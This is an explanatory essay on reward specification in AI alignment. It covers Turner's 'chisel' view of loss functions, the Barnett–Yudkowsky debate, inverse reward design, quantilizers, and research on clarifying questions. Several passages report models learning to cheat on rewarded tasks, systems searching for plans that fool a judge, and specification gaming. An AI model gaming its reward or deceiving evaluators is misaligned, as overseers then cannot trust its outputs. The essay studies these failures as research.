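Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for a reward function that captures what people want. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticises an approach in which developers write such a function, train a system with it, and get the system to care only about scoring well. The function would have to give high scores only to good plans, even when a very capable system is looking for flaws in the function. Turner calls this robust grading and considers it unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural.

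Suppose a developer wants a system to make diamonds, and trains it to find plans that a very intelligent judge expects to produce many of them. If this works perfectly, the system aims for high estimates from the judge, not for diamonds. It will make diamonds only if no other plan gets a higher estimate. Turner is 95% confident that plans unrelated to the goal can fool rules of this kind, because there are so many possible plans and real-world judgements are inexact. The developer must then also build a judge that can't be tricked, because the system will try to trick it.

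Turner suggests thinking of a loss function as a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. During training, a score strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to the behaviour it scored. If a system gets a reward for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the computations that made it do so. The system does not automatically come to want the reward.

On this view, the score a rule would give an answer has no direct effect if the system never produces that answer in training. A system playing CoastRunners that never steered its boat into the lagoon would not learn to circle there, even though the game's score would have rewarded circling. A rule could therefore score most conceivable answers wrongly and still train a good system.

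Turner has also asked what it would mean for a loss function to be "aligned" with the goal of writing good novels. He thinks we learn little from the phrase about the system that training would produce. He would prefer developers to describe how they want the system to think and act, and explain why a particular loss should lead to that. For example, a developer might train a system to predict the text of published novels and then reward it for repairing plot holes. Neither rule measures whether a novel is good, but together they might produce a system that writes better novels, without the developer having to find out exactly why a reader found a book dull.

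Good evidence supports part of this view. Training on next-word prediction has produced systems that give sensible replies, although the loss function does not express that goal. Jose and Stastny's results also support Turner, because changing the instructions changed how far the misbehaviour spread even though the cheating was still rewarded. Turner's own example is people, whose values developed with the help of reward circuits in the brain but are not simply a wish to activate those circuits. This is weaker evidence for AI, since people learn in very different bodies and surroundings.

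### Training still follows the reward

Developers have less freedom than the chisel comparison suggests, because training reinforces whatever the rule rewards. Even with the inoculating instructions, Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat. A developer who wants working code needs a rule that doesn't reward cheating, whether or not it captures everything a maintainer wants.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI that learns like a brain might behave, agrees with Turner on several points. When asked which loss function would be right, he answered that it may be a trick question because no such function exists. He argues that the brain's built-in loss functions can't refer directly to a learned idea such as one's children having fulfilling lives, though people do come to care about such things. He also thinks nobody can predict what a system will do from its reward function without knowing how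 it learns.

But Byrnes thinks it matters whether a rule rewards the right behaviour. Even a rule that rewards a system exactly when it does what its designer wants may give it the wrong motive, such as wanting only to collect the reward. A rule that sometimes rewards bad behaviour as well would probably only make things worse. Reward shaping is a possible exception, since it can help a system learn even though it misstates the goal. Turner could accept most of this, because he objects to treating a rule as the expression of a goal, not to checking which behaviour it rewards.

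The chisel argument also gets weaker as the search gets longer. An error in the scoring rule is harmless until the system encounters it, and a system that tries more answers is more likely to do so. In best-of-*n*, the score selects the answer directly instead of training the model, so if the rule wrongly ranks an answer first, that answer is returned.

Turner's alternative also requires developers to predict how training will change a system's thinking, which is difficult, as the failure of Jose and Stastny's protective documents showed.

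### Can a language model supply the standard?

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, no program could read a description of a rescue and judge it sensibly. Today's language models can reject a plan to blow up the building, although nobody wrote them a rule about explosions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued, against Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values.

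Barnett claims that developers now have something more useful than a machine with private knowledge of human values. They can give GPT-4 a description of an outcome and get back a readable judgement, often close to what a person would say. This is roughly the function the user of the Outcome Pump lacked. Barnett stresses that he is not accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

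Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024 saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay is about the complexity of human values, which matters for what a superintelligent machine would have to want, not for what it could understand or predict. In reply to Barnett, he argued that alignment would still be too hard even with a perfect evaluator, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. Barnett answered that this is the inner alignment problem and doesn't refute his narrower claim about outer alignment.

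Barnett is right that writing an excellent scoring rule is a different problem from building a system that cares about what the rule measures, and someone could solve the first without solving the second. But Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding and wanting also matters in practice. Anthropic's strict instructions gave models the right standard, but the models still learned to cheat from training.

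A more direct objection to Barnett is that a scoring rule has to work on the answers a search finds, as well as on ordinary ones. The weak verifier in Mahmoud's medical experiment, for example, gave more and more false credit as training went on. A language model that rejects a plan in which a building explodes may approve one that leads to a subtler disaster, and a strong search will tend to select plans the model misjudges. The model also judges only a description of the plan, which may leave out the dangerous step.

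GPT-4 and its successors make everyday standards much easier to apply than they were in 2007. A language model's judgement may be all someone needs to choose among six summaries. But its agreement with people on ordinary cases doesn't show that its judgement will stay reliable during a long search for high-scoring answers. It also doesn't settle whose judgement the model should match when people disagree.

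### Reading a reward as evidence

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, uses the term "value specification" for work on better objectives and "error tolerance" for work on systems that remain safe when the objective is imperfect. Error tolerance would make the argument about perfect rules less urgent, but each method for achieving it depends on its own assumptions.

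Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot crossing a map to reach a target. The designer wrote the reward with dirt paths and grass in mind, but the robot's new map also contains lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk through the lava.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it produces good behaviour on the map she has in mind:

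P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e<sup>β*V*</sup>

Here *V* is the true value, on the designer's map, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The number β reflects how reliably designers choose good rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work backwards:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the designer's map has two routes, one over four squares of dirt and the other over two squares of grass. Each square of dirt loses the robot 1 point. The robot assigns equal probability to a true penalty of 3 points or 1 point per square of grass. The designer chooses a reward that sends the robot over the dirt instead of one that sends it over the grass.

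| True cost of a grass square | Value of the dirt route | Value of the grass route | Chance that she picks the dirt reward, if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −6 | 88% |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 12% |

The robot started with even odds, so it now assigns an 88% probability to the penalty for grass being 3. But the designer's map had no lava, so her choice would have been equally likely whatever the true penalty for lava. If the robot started with even odds that lava was harmless or disastrous, its odds are still even.

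Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning. The robot considers several rewards its designer might plausibly have intended and picks the route that does best in the worst case, so it goes round the lava. In their simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

The method assumes that the reward works in the situations the designer considered. This was not true for the supervisor who confused two switches. The robot must also be able to distinguish lava from grass and account for the possibility that lava is dangerous. But a robot cautious enough to avoid every unfamiliar surface will also avoid a safe new bridge.

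A recent method applies a similar kind of caution to language models. When choosing among many answers, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual ones, where reward models are less reliable:

cautious score = reward model's score − λα

where α is larger for more unusual answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1. An ordinary answer with a score of 5 and an α of 0.2 gets 4.8, and beats a strange answer with a score of 8 and an α of 4. The distance penalty described earlier restricts how far the whole policy may move, while this one corrects the score of each answer.

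The correction works if the answers that fool the reward model look unusual. Flattery is common in ordinary conversation, so it might receive little penalty, while a brilliant, original answer might receive a large one.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary answers

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is another way to tolerate a faulty scoring rule. It starts with a collection of ordinary answers, such as those a person might write. It ranks them by score, keeps a top share such as 10%, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises its score.

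Keeping the top 10% makes any answer at most ten times as likely as before. If ordinary answers cause an average of $1 of harm, the quantilizer's answers therefore cause at most $10 on average. If it keeps the top 1%, the limit is $100. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or includes it in the rule. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on harm.

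In the earlier example, where a fault gave one candidate in 1,000 an enormous bonus, a long search for the top scorer did no better than a random choice. The table shows how well a quantilizer does with a very large pool of the same candidates.

| Share kept | Chance of picking a faulty candidate | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.19 |
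| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

Adding more candidates to the pool doesn't change these results, whereas it ruins a search for the single highest score. But someone still has to choose what share of the candidates to keep. Keeping 1% works well here, while keeping 0.1% leaves only faulty candidates. Without knowing how common the faults are, choosing the right share is as hard as knowing when to stop a search early.

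The limit has an advantage over the distance penalty because it applies to each answer separately, while the penalty restricts only the average. If one in a million ordinary answers has a certain fault, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% would produce that fault in at most one in 100,000 answers.

The guarantee depends on ordinary answers being fairly safe. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the harm from each answer may be unknown, but the average harm across ordinary answers has a known limit. A quantilizer can therefore still produce answers with common faults. If 5% of ordinary replies flatter the user, and user ratings put all of them in the top 10%, a quantilizer that picks at random from that 10% will flatter the user half the time.

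MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games, partly because the limits multiply. A quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole essays is safer than choosing each sentence this way, but it requires generating many whole essays.

Carey (2019) identified another condition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The rule may greatly overrate some answers, but there must be a limit to how much it underrates others. Suppose the rule ignores huge benefits in some ordinary answers and equally huge harms in others. The average looks safe because they cancel out. If the harmful answers score higher, the quantilizer keeps them and discards the beneficial ones.

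Experiments have produced mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizer on a small grid. Some squares were worth 0.9 points, and one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning method spent nearly all its time on the faulty square. The quantilizer collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. The quantilizer's best setting depended on how many good squares the grid had.

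Carey tried three harder tasks, using recordings of human players to represent ordinary behaviour. In a pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which Carey counted as cheating. In another task, a car had to get over a hill, but the written rule rewarded it for being further to the right. In the third, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the written rule rewarded it for leaning forward.

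The systems that maximised these rules did badly at all three real tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but the detailed results are less favourable. Compared with imitating the human players, the strictest quantilizer was much better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse at pinball and driving. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The systems had to learn ordinary behaviour from limited recordings, so they didn't fully meet the theory's assumptions.

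### Asking before starting

A system can also ask people what they want when their instructions are unclear. Taylor and colleagues explain why this is difficult with an old story about an army that trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine. They call the story a parable, and it may not be true.

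A better system would detect that both sunshine and the type of tank explain its examples. It could then show someone an American tank on a sunny day and ask what it was, and the answer would rule out sunshine as the correct test. But the system would first have to consider both explanations, and Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are often too confident to detect the ambiguity.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how much asking clarifying questions helps models with programming. They used GPT-5 to rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified so that important information was missing. One model read the incomplete issue and asked questions, and a simulated user answered them from the original text. A separate coding system then tried to solve the issue. The main comparison covered 250 issues, and a solution counted as correct if it passed the project's tests.

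| Information given to the coding system | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete issue only | 22.4% | 0 |
| With answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| With answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| With answers to the specially trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Original issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The specially trained model, with only 8 billion parameters, recovered 75% of the performance lost by removing the information. It did about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of only three issues, but asked about 40% fewer questions. Asking more questions didn't consistently help. As the number grew, the user could answer a smaller share of them.

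Error messages had the strongest link with success, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the kinds of information reliably. The trained model asked about errors much more often than GPT-5 did. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, the trained model asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces came from a particular internal feature of the typesetting program, which a user might not know.

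The researchers' scoring rule for training the model to ask good questions had four equal parts. A question should ask for new information, be specific to the issue, be answerable, and concern something likely to help. When they left out answerability, the coding system solved only 24.4% of issues, barely more than with no questions. They rewarded asking for new information because a model could otherwise score well by asking for something the user had just said. For example, if the user said a build had failed with exit code 1, the model might ask for the exit code.

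These results are encouraging for tasks where the user knows the answer but left it out. The simulated user had the complete issue and answered from it every time. A real user may not know the answer, may give a wrong one or may lose patience. Even if the coding system got every answer, the tests it has to pass still wouldn't capture everything maintainers want.

A different problem arises when people's standards are still forming. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested questions asked before any code was written, when the user had nothing to judge. Some of Shankar's participants relaxed a rule after reading the model's answers, but would have insisted on it if asked that early.
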